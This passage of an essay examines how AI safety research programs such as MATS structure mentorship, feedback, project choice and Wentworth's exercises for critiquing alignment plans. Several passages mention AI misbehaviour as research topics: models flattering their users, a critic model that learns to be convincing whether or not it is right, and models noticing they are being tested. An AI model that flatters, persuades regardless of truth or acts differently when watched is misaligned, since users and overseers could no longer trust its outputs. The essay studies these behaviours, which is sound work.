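Satisfaction with mentors and feedback rose by about half a point when mentors chose the topics. One would expect this, since mentors have more to say about questions they picked and more reason to care about the answers. But only 19 of 45 participants returned a form in the sixth edition, compared with 18 of 22 in the fifth, and unhappy participants may have been less likely to respond. The camp had also become much more selective, accepting 49 of 229 applicants instead of 23 of 39. Productivity ratings hardly changed across formats.

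Mentors didn't keep much control over the topics. The same organiser reported during the sixth edition that half or more of the teams had ended up exploring something other than what their mentor had planned. About three mentors were slightly negative about the experience and three were positive.

The current format gives leads practice in choosing a question and defending it, but most participants aren't leads. The tenth edition had 31 leads and 156 team members, so about five in six participants joined a project that a lead had already planned and revised with the organisers' help.

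For a newcomer with three months, it's probably best for the mentor to set the topic and the participant to write the plan. The mentor can rule out questions that are hopeless or already answered, and the participant still has to identify the plan's assumptions and decide what to do first. MATS comes close with its research plan, but participants submit it midway through, when they may already have lost several weeks to a bad assumption.

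### The case for judging only the revision

When the first draft doesn't count, applicants can safely admit what they don't know. This helps people from other professions, who may have a good idea but have never seen a written theory of change. The revision also shows how applicants respond to criticism, which matters because they will have to change course when an experiment fails.

The person who comments on a proposal may also decide whether to accept it, as Kralisch did with the technical projects, so it's safer for an applicant to accept the reviewer's suggestions than to argue. One of the organisers writes in *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI* that they take projects "well-scoped around an aim to robustly help pause/stop AI." This tells applicants what the organisers want, but someone who doubts part of the case for pausing or stopping AI has little to gain by saying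 so in the proposal.

The camp reduces this pressure by accepting projects that contradict each other. Some of its leads think aligning AI is fairly easy and others think it is impossible. The organisers ask only that a project make sense under "some reasonable assumptions," though they still decide which assumptions are reasonable. Outside advisers are therefore most useful when they disagree with the organiser, because the applicant then has to choose between them and give a reason.

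Help can also hide a lead's weaknesses. In the invented example, much of the revised plan came from the organiser's comment that a model might notice a test and behave the same anyway, so the revision doesn't show whether the lead would have thought of this alone. A language model could also turn a page of comments into a polished plan in under a minute, and the camp's call for the 2026 edition contained no rule against using one. The camp recorded five cancelled projects in its ninth edition, alongside 29 teams, but didn't give the reasons, so it isn't clear whether a stricter review would have caught them.

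The call is the organisers' best chance to find out what the lead understands. They could ask about a problem that nobody has raised in the comments, such as what it would mean if the model also labelled half the ordinary requests as tests. A lead who understands the project will see that the model may be labelling requests as tests indiscriminately, and that the number of tests it catches means little without the number of false alarms.

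## How mentors differ in giving feedback

Once a project starts, the mentor takes over questioning it, and programs mostly let mentors do this in their own way. MATS (2025) told applicants that its mentors vary considerably in how much they influence the choice of project, whether they focus on details or strategy, whether they care more about outputs or processes, and how often they can meet. This is partly because programs recruit mentors mainly for their research. For winter 2024–25, MATS had 12 advisers from the field rate 87 mentor applicants and generally accepted those who scored at least seven out of ten. It also used participants' ratings of returning mentors, mainly to decide how many participants to assign to each.

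### Who picks the project

According to Rocket and colleagues, mentors in winter 2023–24 most often "shaped" their participants' projects. Some were more directive and assigned a topic or offered a list. The descriptions MATS published for autumn 2026 show that mentors' approaches vary widely.

| Stream | Who picks the project | Regular meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | Mentor and participant, guided by the group's research goals | At least one hour a week, often two or three |
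| Anthropic | Participants state preferences after about a week of trials | Weekly with mentors |
| Monitoring AI agents for deception | Mentor, with everyone on the same project | Two one-hour group calls a week |
| Defensive cybersecurity tests | Mentors | One hour a week |
| AI and biosecurity | Participant, if the mentor agrees | Two half-hours a week |

When a mentor sets the project, the participant starts quickly but gets little practice in choosing a question. On the MATS website, one mentor, who divides the program into short sprints with regular deadlines, tells applicants not to expect to work on their own ideas.

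Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic give participants in their joint stream a long time to choose a project. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a participant's account of early 2026, describes spending about five of the 12 weeks on small experiments in search of a project, when most teams seemed to spend two at most. Participants get more criticism of their ideas this way, but have only about seven weeks left for the project itself. Even with two experienced mentors, the participant would have pursued two dead-end ideas if other participants hadn't mentioned in casual conversation that somebody was already working on them.

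Anthropic's researchers use a sensible compromise for a short program. They pitch projects at the start, participants can pitch their own, and everyone gets about a week to try some before stating a preference. Participants can find out within days if they dislike a project, and they still get a mentor who wants the work done.

Experienced people also disagree about how hard a first project should be. In the comments on *Picking Mentors for Research Programmes*, a 2023 essay by a MATS participant, one commenter argued that newcomers overvalue ambitious projects and would learn more by repeating a published experiment with better analysis. Another replied that new graduate students at top universities tend to make the opposite mistake and look too hard for something straightforward.

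### How often to meet

The median participant in winter 2023–24 estimated that their mentor spent 2.0 hours a week communicating with them. The mean was 3.0 hours, so a minority must have had far more. Rocket and colleagues report an average rating of 8.0 out of 10 for how effectively mentors communicated.

In 2026, a research manager at MATS's London office described a default with much less contact, one 30-minute meeting a week that covered only the research done and what to do next. The earlier figure isn't directly comparable because it includes messages and comments as well as meetings. Half an hour is also less than MATS's stated minimum of an hour a week, so either many streams fall short of that minimum or MATS counts time outside the regular meeting.

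A group that backs new organisations has one of the lightest schedules, offering 45 minutes every other week in MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* track. That is less than four hours over ten weeks, compared with 20 to 30 for someone at the Alignment Research Center who meets their mentor for two or three hours a week. The group also answers messages and adds meetings on request, which suits the self-starters it wants, but a beginner who doesn't know when to ask would do badly.

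Mentors who meet participants more often also hear about mistakes sooner. If a participant makes a mistake at a random moment, a mentor who sees them once a week will hear about it three and a half days later on average. The biosecurity mentor in the table, who meets participants on Mondays and Thursdays, would hear about it in less than two days on average. However, half-hour meetings may be too short to work through a confusing experiment.

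The participant in Turner and Cloud's stream found that mentors were usually unavailable but had patches of free time. The participant advises answering mentors' messages at once, because a few minutes of midweek feedback are so valuable.

### How closely to look

Rocket and colleagues found that the average mentor gave high-level feedback on a project's direction and engaged with some of its details. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the internals of AI models, has explained why mentors might best spend their time on direction. He wrote in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* (2025) that research taste takes a long time to acquire, because researchers rarely get clear feedback on it, but very little time to use. A mentor may see within minutes that a line of work is a dead end, which could take a participant a month to find out.

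But advice on direction is unreliable if the results behind it are flawed. The participant in Turner and Cloud's stream tried using Anthropic's coding agent to run four substantial experiments at once. All four had critical logical flaws, because the participant couldn't keep track of them well enough to supervise the agent. The participant could manage two at a time. Coding agents have improved since then, but a mentor who sees only a graph still can't tell whether the experiment behind it was sound.

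Someone less senior can often review work closely. One of the more junior MATS mentors told applicants in 2023 that they were happy to review code, which some senior mentors might be too busy to do. In the autumn 2026 stream on modelling pandemics, participants meet the mentor for 30 to 60 minutes a week and can also expect feedback about once a week from a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people looking for time-consuming help such as mentorship should consider asking someone more junior than the best-known person in the field.

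Mentors also choose whether to comment on results or on how the participant works. Correcting a result is quicker and improves the paper, while comments on working habits take longer to help but can prevent the same error in later experiments. The participant in Turner and Cloud's stream repeated several mistakes in setting up experiments, thinking each time that it wouldn't happen again, and mildly regrets not keeping a log of them. A mentor who looks only at results could correct each of these mistakes without noticing the pattern.

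### In a group, alone or in writing

In Turner and Cloud's stream, one participant and a teammate had just under an hour each Thursday morning to present their experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week. The feedback was precise, but the participant often found it "a little soul-crushing" to learn that a full day's work had been doomed from the start.

Group meetings save a mentor from repeating the same advice, and they work best when participants have similar problems, as in the stream where everyone works on the same monitoring project. But participants may say less in front of their peers. In winter 2023–24, one mentor switched from group to individual meetings after participants asked for this through their research manager, apparently because they preferred not to ask the mentor directly.

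Written comments let a busy mentor respond at any hour, and the participant can reread them. The mentors in one 2026 stream on protection against engineered pathogens prefer comments in a shared document for anything substantial and use Slack for quick questions. Written feedback works less well when neither the mentor nor the participant knows what is wrong, because each guess may take a day to answer.

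According to MATS, another mentor spends the weekly hour going through the participant's research log. Reading the log together is a good way to make bad results harder to hide, because participants who choose what to present can leave out failed runs, but would have to deliberately delete them from a log.

Mentors can demand too much writing. One manager in London asked a research team to send goals every morning, send a report every evening, and prepare slides for weekly individual meetings, but the researchers were unhappy with this.

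### SPAR's advice to mentors

On an earlier version of its website, SPAR asked mentors to meet the whole team every week and each participant every week or two. It also expected them to keep in touch through a messaging service and have a system for tracking tasks. If a mentor with four participants and two hours a week held a one-hour team meeting every week and a half-hour meeting with each participant every two weeks, they would again have no time left to read drafts.

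SPAR asked mentors for "constructive and friendly feedback when necessary" and left them to decide how to deliver bad news. "When necessary" is a weak point, because beginners working remotely for a few hours a week can't easily tell whether a silent mentor is satisfied or hasn't looked at their work. They need to hear when it is going well too.

### Telling applicants what to expect

For winter 2023–24, each MATS mentor wrote a personal fit statement describing their style to applicants. The New York University team wrote that each mentor would probably lead a separate project with a small team. Participants could choose one of these projects at the start, or propose their own if it matched a mentor's interests. They could expect a weekly hour-long meeting for each project, occasional individual meetings, meetings of the whole stream and detailed comments on drafts. Mentors would typically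 answer messages within 48 hours.

An applicant could learn from this that they would share the weekly hour with their teammates, and that a question sent on Monday might get no answer until Wednesday, so they would need to be able to keep working while they waited. But they couldn't tell how harsh the comments would be, or whether a mentor who had doubts about the project would say so without being asked.

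*Picking Mentors for Research Programmes* recommends sending former participants a short message with specific questions, because mentors know less about how their criticism feels to a beginner than about their own schedules. Some mentors commented that they would answer such questions themselves, although one guessed that many mentors don't volunteer the information.

Good statements also discourage some people. The biosecurity mentor's refusal to debug code probably does this, and the junior mentor who offered code reviews in 2023 told people who wanted to develop their own ideas from scratch that they should probably look elsewhere.

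### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda has worked with about 60 participants, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page. Unlike most mentors, Nanda gives a lot of training before deciding whom to supervise. The 30 trainees in winter 2023–24 started with three weeks of online sessions. They watched Nanda do research live and brainstorm open problems, attended lectures, read papers in groups and programmed in pairs. Live research is useful because trainees see an expert get confused and decide what to try next, which finished papers usually leave out.

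Participants then spent two weeks in pairs on a research sprint that largely decided which ten would advance. The successful pairs continued with their sprint projects, so they had already received criticism of an early version when the main program began. Another 14 people audited the training, knowing they couldn't advance. They could do the sprint, but as far as MATS knows, none completed it. The chance of a place probably motivated the regular participants, though the auditors may have had less time.

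MATS published accounts from two earlier trainees. Jay Bailey, who trained in winter 2022–23 and wasn't selected for the next phase, called the stream demanding but said Nanda was very clear that there was no shame in finding it a bad fit. The training helped Bailey decide whether to pursue the subject long term. Itamar Pres, who took part in summer 2023, valued the paper critiques, the research walkthroughs and Nanda's feedback on Pres's own intuitions. Pres was still figuring things out during the sprint, but came away more confident, more sceptical and eager to do more research. Both accounts are believable, but MATS chose them to support its claim that the training was worthwhile even for people who went no further, and trainees who left discouraged would have been less likely to write one.

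By 2025, Nanda was asking applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem before applying. About 32 would enter a five-week online phase, and about eight would advance to 12 weeks in person, working in pairs. Each pair would get an hour and a half of Nanda's time a week, making six hours for the four pairs. If Nanda met the eight separately for the same total time, each would get 45 minutes and have no partner who knew the project.

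The online phase has less supervision. Nanda warned applicants that "there's one of me and 30+ of you," and that some people find the competition very stressful. Of the trainees who didn't advance in the previous round, Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers, and five found other mentors.

In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (updated September 2025), Nanda also advises people who get little supervision to start with projects of one to five days and first learn the skills that give quick feedback, such as running and interpreting experiments. After each project, they should spend at least an hour reviewing what worked, what went wrong and what to do differently. Nanda suggests leaving research taste for later, partly because it's much faster to learn with a mentor, and warns that beginners often become confident in their ideas before they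 can recognise the bad ones.

Nanda suggests that people using a language model as a critic tell it somebody else wrote the text and ask for help giving that person direct feedback. Models tend to flatter the user, and this framing makes flattery less likely. The model's feedback won't supply the judgment of someone who has watched similar projects fail, but it is easy to get between meetings.

### Telling or asking

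Past participants have told Nanda that they value the criticism and ideas, but that Nanda can be "fairly blunt with feedback." In *Socratic Persuasion* (2025), Nanda recommends a gentler method of breaking an argument into one to three key steps, turning each into a question and asking the questions one at a time. If an answer is unexpected, the mentor learns where the disagreement is or finds out that they have missed something.

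Suppose a participant plans to build a lie detector by studying a language model instructed to lie. The mentor suspects that the detector will only learn to recognise the instructions. Saying so takes ten seconds, but the participant may agree without understanding why. If the mentor instead asks how the detector would do on lies the model wasn't told to tell, the participant might see the problem on their own. Or the participant might reply that they have already planned that test, in which case the mentor's objection was wrong and the question took only a minute.

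Nanda uses a similar approach for slow work. When a participant spends a month on a project that seems to have needed only a week, Nanda first asks how fast they could do it again with the general lessons they have learned. This keeps the conversation on the next project instead of on guilt about the last one. If the participant thinks the pace was reasonable, the two go through one step in detail to see whether it could have been faster.

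One reader of *Socratic Persuasion* objected that Socratic questions would put them on alert for manipulation, because the person asking has an answer in mind and seems to be hiding it. Nanda replied that the questions make the asker's opinion clear, and that the method depends on trust, which exists because mentor and participant both want the research to succeed. This reply works well for participants who already have a place, but it is weaker in the online phase, where the same mentor will turn down three quarters of the trainees and a wrong answer may feel like a failed test. A mentor can reduce the problem by stating their opinion first and then asking what is wrong with it.

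Asking questions also takes longer, and Nanda concedes that it can feel patronising. If the participant has used the wrong file, the mentor should say so. Questions are worth the time when the participant has made an error of judgment and will face similar decisions again. John Wentworth, another mentor, has designed exercises to get newcomers to find the flaws in their own ideas.

### What mentors want from participants

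After the summer and autumn rounds of 2022, a MATS contractor interviewed seven current and former mentors about which qualities they valued in junior researchers. The mentors mentioned technical skill and a concrete understanding of how AI could go wrong, but also talked a lot about motivation and social skills. Their most promising participants stayed energetic after one or two directions had failed, and found help from other participants or local researchers when they got stuck. Many others wasted a lot of time trying to work everything out alone.

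Some mentors also thought they could have used their limited meeting time better if participants had explained more quickly what they had done and what was blocking them. A winter 2023–24 mentor similarly described one or two "hidden talents" held back by things like poor communication. Seven interviews are too few to rank these qualities, and the contractor didn't report how many mentors named each one. But the complaint about meetings is plausible, because a participant who spends 20 minutes of a half-hour meeting on background leaves ten for feedback.

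The contractor noticed that newcomers tend to worry about things other than what mentors look for, such as not being brilliant or lacking a PhD. Mentors can correct this with little effort by telling participants what they do look for. They can also show participants a good update, for example one that opens with the week's main result and the decision the participant needs help with.

### Settling a style in the first week

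A mismatch of styles is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. *Picking Mentors for Research Programmes* describes participants who wavered at the start because they were waiting for direction from mentors who wanted them to find their own. Such a mentor may think the participant lacks initiative. Other participants received a ready-made project but would have liked more freedom. In winter 2023–24, one participant reported realising too late that a mentor wanted them just to code, without thinking about the larger questions.

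Distance makes such problems harder to spot. The essay describes a team that treated its mentor, who was on another continent, as a boss who needed reports. The team wished it had realised sooner that it could treat the mentor as a collaborator. A remote mentor can't drop in and see that a project has stalled, and participants naturally want to hide it. Warning signs include updates with only good news and a mentor who keeps answering questions about strategy by assigning another task.

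MATS (2026) tells applicants that participants spend part of the early weeks learning how their mentor prefers to work and what good progress looks like. In a ten-week program, participants would do better to ask about both on the first day. The participant and mentor should settle who can change the research question and by when, what the participant will send before each meeting, and how long to stay stuck before writing to the mentor. If the mentor doesn't read code, they should agree on who will. The participant should also ask whether the mentor will raise doubts about the project unprompted, because otherwise the participant may mistake silence for approval.

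Mentors and participants should also agree on a realistic result. In winter 2023–24, fewer mentors felt that the program had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors hoping for more than was possible in ten weeks. A participant who knows that one solid experiment would count as success has less reason to hide a slow week.

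People are bad at predicting how they will take criticism, so a trial during the first week is useful. The participant can write a page about the project, and the mentor can comment on it as they plan to comment on later work. If the participant then can't restate the main objection, or is too discouraged to continue, the mentor still has nine weeks to change their approach.

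## Teaching newcomers to criticise their own alignment ideas

A mentor who finds a flaw in a participant's plan improves that plan, but won't be there to check the next one. In the summer 2022 round of MATS, John Wentworth tried out ways of teaching participants to find the flaws themselves. Few people had tried to teach this directly. *AI safety technical pipeline does not teach how to start having novel thoughts*, a note on Issa Rice's wiki, describes the usual method as giving newcomers things to read and discuss, then "hop[ing] you can think real good by osmosis."

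### Why newcomers propose the same plans

Wentworth explained the reasoning behind the training in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), a LessWrong post. Wentworth argues that most newcomers to alignment research start with the same plans, so bets on them aren't independent. The argument responds to some people who favour funding nearly everyone who wants to try the research, in the hope that many independent bets will include a few big successes.

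Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest training an AI to help align AI. The helper might interpret another model's internals, point out problems in its plans or design a safer system. People who know fewer of the standard arguments suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems until they go away. Theorists tend to reinvent methods in which a machine infers what people want by watching them, and Wentworth started with one of these.

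Wentworth estimates, from very limited data, that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. Philosophers seem faster because they already know some related hard problems. Wentworth expects people who spend all their time on the details of one approach to be slower. The training was meant to shorten the five years by having participants propose a plan, attack it, repair or drop it, and start again.

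### One round, step by step

The main exercise is the Alignment Game Tree. Participants list plans for aligning AI, then the ways each plan fails, then repairs, then the ways the repairs fail. According to *MATS Models*, Wentworth's description of the summer training, about 15 people wrote the first tree together in one giant nested list. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many participants complained that it was unmanageable. In the next round in late 2022, participants worked in groups of two or three. One person listed as many plans as possible and the others tried to break them, so each group covered many plans quickly instead of a few in depth.

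Suppose two participants begin with the popular idea of training one AI to criticise another's plans. Part of their document might look like this:

- Plan: Hide errors in plans and reward a critic model for finding them. Then carry out an AI's plan only if the critic finds nothing wrong.
  - Hole: People can only hide errors they understand, and a more capable AI might make other kinds.
    - Repair: Reward the critic for any objection that convinces a human judge.
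      - Hole: The critic will learn to be convincing, whether or not it is right.
        - Repair: Train a second model to answer the critic, and let the judge hear both.
          - Hole: The judge may side with the better arguer.

The pair could now try another of Wentworth's exercises, which is to look for existing evidence. A jury trial is the closest familiar case of two sides arguing before a judge. Juries are far from perfect at reaching the truth, which Wentworth considers a bad sign for the plan. But most defendants would rather have a lawyer than face the prosecutor alone, so a second model might improve the judge's decisions without making them reliable.

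Next, the pair try a different plan, such as training a model on human feedback. People will sometimes reward a wrong answer because it looks right, which is the same problem that made the critic fail. Wentworth calls a problem that recurs across different plans a "taut constraint" and thinks researchers should tackle it directly. In the late 2022 round, participants returned to the tree in the fifth week to look for such problems, after reading the material that most directly challenged their preferred strategies.

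The pair could then drop the critic and look for a plan that relies less on human judges, or keep part of it and test how well it helps people. They would measure whether people find more hidden errors with the critic than alone, and how often they believe it when it reports an error that isn't there. The next round starts from whichever version the pair choose.

Beginners may run out of plans and objections before they reach a taut constraint. A participant in the late 2022 round wrote in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* that doing the exercise quickly requires knowing the existing proposals and their weaknesses by heart. They suggested keeping descriptions of them open while building the tree.

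Listing many plans also makes it easier to let one go. In *The Feeling of Idea Scarcity* (2022), Wentworth argues that people cling to their first big idea because they don't have another. Finding more ideas works better than telling them to fight the attachment, which usually fails because most people can't control their emotions that well and then feel bad about that failure too. But one commenter, DragonGod, had the opposite problem, with over 10,000 words of unpublished drafts, and wished to stick with any idea for months. Someone like that probably needs encouragement to finish a project more than another session of finding holes in their ideas.

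### Why Wentworth held back

Wentworth gave participants little object-level feedback, mainly to keep them from getting into the habit of deferring to a mentor. Wentworth thinks these exercises are generally best done with peers, because people hesitate to question a senior person's judgment. Reading experienced researchers' work and occasionally asking for their comments can help, but participants should end up looking for holes without being told to.

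Participants also practised drawing out each other's ideas before anyone criticised them. Each team of three had a facilitator, who asked for examples and repeated the idea back but didn't suggest solutions or point out failures. Wentworth's reason was that listeners can easily replace a vague new idea with their own by accident. In the invented example, a facilitator would ask what kind of plan the critic reads and what a hidden error looks like. Wentworth found that almost nobody asked for concrete examples persistently enough.

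The exception to holding back was an exercise called "train a shoulder John". *Shoulder Advisors 101*, a primer by a former rationality instructor, describes a shoulder advisor as an imagined copy of someone you know who comments on what you're doing. Participants received intensive feedback for two days so that they could build a "John model" to predict what Wentworth would say. They spent a third day doing the same with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. Wentworth chose this framing to keep the predicted opinions separate from the participants' own. A participant could then think, "Wentworth would say this avoids the hard part, but I disagree."

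*Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, which John Wentworth wrote after a feedback session on participants' ideas that summer, illustrates what a participant's mental model of Wentworth should predict. The objection Wentworth considers most important is that a project avoids the hard parts of alignment, often by leaving them to a future AI. Wentworth also objects to studying only a model's outward behaviour. Participants can apply such principles to a new idea within seconds, but other researchers dispute some of them. For example, one commenter asked what to do if a hard part turned out to be impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it was.

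Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, doubted that participants could keep an imagined adviser's views separate from their own. Kulveit thought the field had probably suffered from too many people training "shoulder Eliezers" and ending up with a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts. Wentworth replied that the separation had worked pretty well. In several conversations, when Wentworth disagreed with a participant, the participant answered, "yup, that's what my John model said."

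Wentworth admitted that this wasn't quite direct evidence, and it addresses only part of Kulveit's worry. The participant had kept their own opinion, but two people can disagree about whether a plan deals with the hard parts while both accepting Wentworth's list of hard parts without question. To check for this, a program could ask participants to explain the problem in their own terms, or to argue for a plan using a different researcher's assumptions.

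### What similar training achieved elsewhere

Other fields have tested something similar. *Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reviews ShadowBox, a method in which learners face a scenario, choose what to do and explain why before seeing how experts reasoned. In its first use, newly promoted fire officers in New York studied the thinking of 14 experienced officers. After training, the new officers' decisions and reasons were closer to those of an expert panel than a matched control group's were.

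This is better evidence than anything from Wentworth's training that people can learn to predict an expert's judgment. But the officers' score measured their agreement with experts, not whether they would notice an expert's mistake. Agreement is also more informative in firefighting, because experienced officers have seen the outcomes of many fires, while nobody has comparable experience aligning an AI far more capable than people.

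The comparison also raises a doubt about relying on peers. When Tallentire and colleagues used a version of the method to train doctors in Scotland, the teaching staff found that learners could openly disagree with an expert on video, but that challenging a colleague's decisions could be awkward or divisive. Newcomers to AI safety may also go easy on a friend's plan. A program could have them start by criticising a published plan by someone who isn't in the room, and write down their own verdict before hearing a mentor's.

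### When the criticism is wrong

Several commenters on Wentworth's post worried that participants would learn to throw away good ideas. One, moridinamael, suspected that researchers reject ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, although perhaps no idea will ever come with that guarantee. The field would then be left with a collection of ideas that people abandoned as soon as they saw a way they might fail.

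Wentworth replied that an example of failure usually stands for a whole class of failures. Newcomers tend to answer that the particular example is unlikely, but there are always some surprises, and a plan that can't cope with them will fail. Wentworth also thought people often say that nobody knows whether something will work even when there is plenty of evidence from similar cases.

In the critic example, "the judge may side with the better arguer" describes a broad class of failures, since it applies whenever the truth is less persuasive than the alternative. "The judge may misread a sentence" is a much narrower problem that a second judge might solve. Pairs rushing through many plans could easily treat the two alike, so they should write beside each hole what else would fail for the same reason, and drop a plan only if the answer is broad.

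Quintin Pope, another researcher, objected that the alignment community dismisses potentially useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons, because it's very hard to reason correctly without experiments. Pope gave the example of rewarding an AI agent for making its user smile, calling it a terrible idea that would probably fail, but said nobody had clearly explained why it had to fail. Wentworth answered that nobody can prove such things in a field this young, and that when an idea looks unlikely to work, most people should move on while perhaps one or two keep looking at it.

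That is a reasonable way to divide a field's effort, but it depends on one or two people choosing to work on the ideas that look unlikely to work. If every program teaches newcomers to dismiss the same ideas, there may be nobody left to pursue them. That is a risk because those judgments can turn out to be wrong. AI companies now use models to help monitor other models, so part of the idea Wentworth heard most often has become ordinary safety work, though this doesn't show that it will be enough for much more capable systems.

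Radford Neal, a statistician, pictured a mentor telling a newcomer why each of their ideas won't work, until the newcomer proposes one that nobody has had before. Neal thought a newcomer used to accepting these dismissals would be unlikely to notice if one was mistaken, and that it's easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in person. Wentworth said this wasn't the proposal at all, and pointed to the minimal feedback and the peer groups.

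This answers Neal's worry about the game tree well, and GeneSmith, another commenter with a similar worry, accepted it. It is less convincing for the three days of intensive feedback. The suggested reading before the second game tree in late 2022 also included Wentworth's own posts on why popular plans fail. Participants at least read those objections in writing, which Neal thought would make them easier to question.

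### Calling the idea a research topic

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, didn't think that training an AI to help align AI was a bad idea. Hubinger agreed that nobody knew how to make its variants work but considered all of them reasonable directions, and would tell newcomers that these are "entire research topics unto themselves" and not yet ideas for solving alignment.

A newcomer who hears this about the critic model still learns that they don't have a plan. But they can stay interested in the subject and look for an open problem within it to work on, such as whether a critic helps people find hidden errors. This feedback is easier to hear than "that won't work", and it suggests a next step.

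It can also be too easy on them. Someone could spend years on tidy experiments with critics without asking whether the approach would work on the systems they worry about. Wentworth expects people in that position to make slow progress. It therefore makes sense for participants to build the tree first and then choose a narrow question about one of the holes, so that those who stay with the topic know its main weakness.

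Nicholas Kross reached Hubinger's diagnosis through Wentworth's exercise. Somebody did "shoulder John" with Kross at an Effective Altruism Global conference, which helped turn Kross away from some bad ideas and towards learning the key problems in more depth. Kross concluded that "my research ideas were actually research topics, instead of ideas." A chance meeting with Yudkowsky also contributed, so the effect of the exercise alone is unclear from Kross's comment. Kross also doesn't say there whether the later research was better.

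### The claim of three years saved

Wentworth trained about a dozen people that summer and thought the program had saved the median participant about three years. The participants' project ideas seemed about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. If every participant had saved that much time, three weeks of training within a three-month program would have saved about 36 years of work.

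The claim rests on what Wentworth called a "very tentative and subjective impression". Wentworth had no comparison group and didn't report scoring the ideas before and after. The saving is measured against a usual five years, which was also a guess. MATS had also selected these participants, some of whom might have improved quickly anyway.

The impression is harder to trust because participants had spent two days learning what Wentworth objects to. Someone who can predict his objections well can offer ideas he will like, whether or not they are better. A fairer test would mix participants' ideas from before and after the program with ideas from more experienced researchers, remove the names, and have the ideas ranked by people who disagree with Wentworth about the hard parts of alignment.

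*MATS Models* reports that people found the workshops valuable after doing each one once, but Wentworth didn't know how often to repeat them or whether the skills would last. He thought producing researchers with skills like his own would take more like a year. He advised most groups against copying the shoulder exercises, which were resource-intensive, but expected most of the rest to work with many more people.

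The late 2022 training tried some of this again. Participants met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. In the first session, they had ten minutes to find a disagreement about alignment with a partner, then repeated the exercise with someone else. The participant who wrote the account mostly had no opinions of their own ready to argue from, and thought it might be worth developing some. This is useful to discover in the first week, because people without their own views are the most likely to adopt a mentor's.

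In the last week, participants presented their plans and Wentworth gave feedback in front of the group. The same participant enjoyed this but thought most of the value came from interesting things Wentworth happened to say, and that people could get the same value by reading a lot of Wentworth's posts. A more concrete plan would have drawn more useful comments. The participant called the program a very good experience overall but didn't say whether it had led them to drop or repair an idea.

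Wentworth agreed in a comment that many of the exercises had needed more time. One exercise, on turning an intuition into a mathematical claim, had worked with earlier groups, but many participants in this one defined a concept precisely without making a claim about it. If Wentworth could misjudge what a new group needed, other programs using the written instructions should expect to misjudge their own groups too.

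### Counting changes of project

When somebody asked what a planned shared house in Berlin for new AI safety researchers could learn from the post, Wentworth recommended watching how often people switch projects, problems or ideas. Switching is a sign of progress if people do it because their understanding has changed. Most of the summer participants had switched several times. Wentworth warned that the measure isn't very robust and would stop being useful if people aimed for it directly.

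Counting how often participants switch projects could mislead even if nobody tries to raise the count. It would favour a participant who switched three times because a mentor frowned at each idea, and who has learned mostly to defer, over one who found a serious flaw in a project, repaired it and kept going. It would also favour someone like DragonGod, who loses interest easily.

Researchers also change direction for reasons that have little to do with finding a flaw. *LitPivot* (2026) reports that the meeting notes of four completed computer science projects recorded 21 changes prompted by earlier literature. Nine made the project more distinct from existing work, while twelve brought it closer, for example by adopting best practices. With about five such changes per project, a program's count of changes in direction would depend heavily on how big a change had to be to qualify.

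*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who changed disciplines when starting a PhD were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional impact. Changing discipline is a much bigger step than dropping a three-week-old project, so we can infer little from this about the right number of switches in a program like MATS. But it is a reason not to assume that people who switch more often will do better work.

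Programs can learn more from participants' decisions to change or keep their projects by asking for the reasons. A participant who switches would write down which objection changed their mind, who raised it first, and what would have to be true for the old plan to work. Someone who can answer only that their mentor didn't like the plan has switched without learning how to judge the next one. Participants who keep their project should also name the most serious flaw they have found in it and explain why they are continuing.

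## Research managers and the separation of support from evaluation

Participants have reason to hide setbacks from a mentor who will judge them, and most MATS participants depend on that judgment. In winter 2023–24, 50 of the 63 participants applied for the program's almost four-month extension. When reviewing applications, according to Rocket and colleagues, the executive team considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the research plan and whether the participant had found outside funding. Mentors may also give their opinion to outside grantmakers.

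MATS first tried to make setbacks easier to admit by giving participants coaches who did not tell the mentor what participants told them. A year later, it replaced most of this coaching with research managers, who also talk to the mentor.

### Coaches who kept secrets

MATS introduced the coaches in winter 2022–23 under the name Scholar Support. In 2023, MATS said one purpose was to resolve problems that participants "would not take to their mentor." Participants could book private meetings about planning, productivity, careers or getting more out of their mentor. MATS called the separation between coaches and evaluators an "airgap", a term for keeping a sensitive computer off any network. The separation may have been less complete than the word suggests, because the coaches met with MATS's leadership, which decided on extensions.

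*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) reports that 49 of that summer's 60 participants booked at least one meeting with the five coaches. The coaches held 197 meetings totaling 160 hours, and ten participants used half of those hours. Some of the 11 who never booked a meeting presumably didn't need help. But to book one, a participant has to notice that they are stuck and admit it, and the people most embarrassed about being stuck are the least likely to do that.

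Confidentiality also limited what the coaches could do. They normally didn't meet mentors, so they couldn't ask whether a participant had misunderstood the project, and they might not hear when a mentor's goals changed. If two participants with the same mentor had different coaches, nobody would notice if both had the same complaint. After the summer, the team found it plausible that strict confidentiality "leaves too much value on the table." It planned to start summarising participants' research for mentors, with the participants' consent.

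One reader of the retrospective would have preferred evaluators whom participants could trust with their weaknesses, but did not know how to achieve this. In the meantime, the reader suggested giving mentors anonymised figures on how many participants have a given problem, such as depression. This is a good idea because it keeps what participants disclose confidential, and a mentor who knows a problem is common may ask about it, but it doesn't help a mentor find out which participant's experiment is failing.

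### Four questions a week

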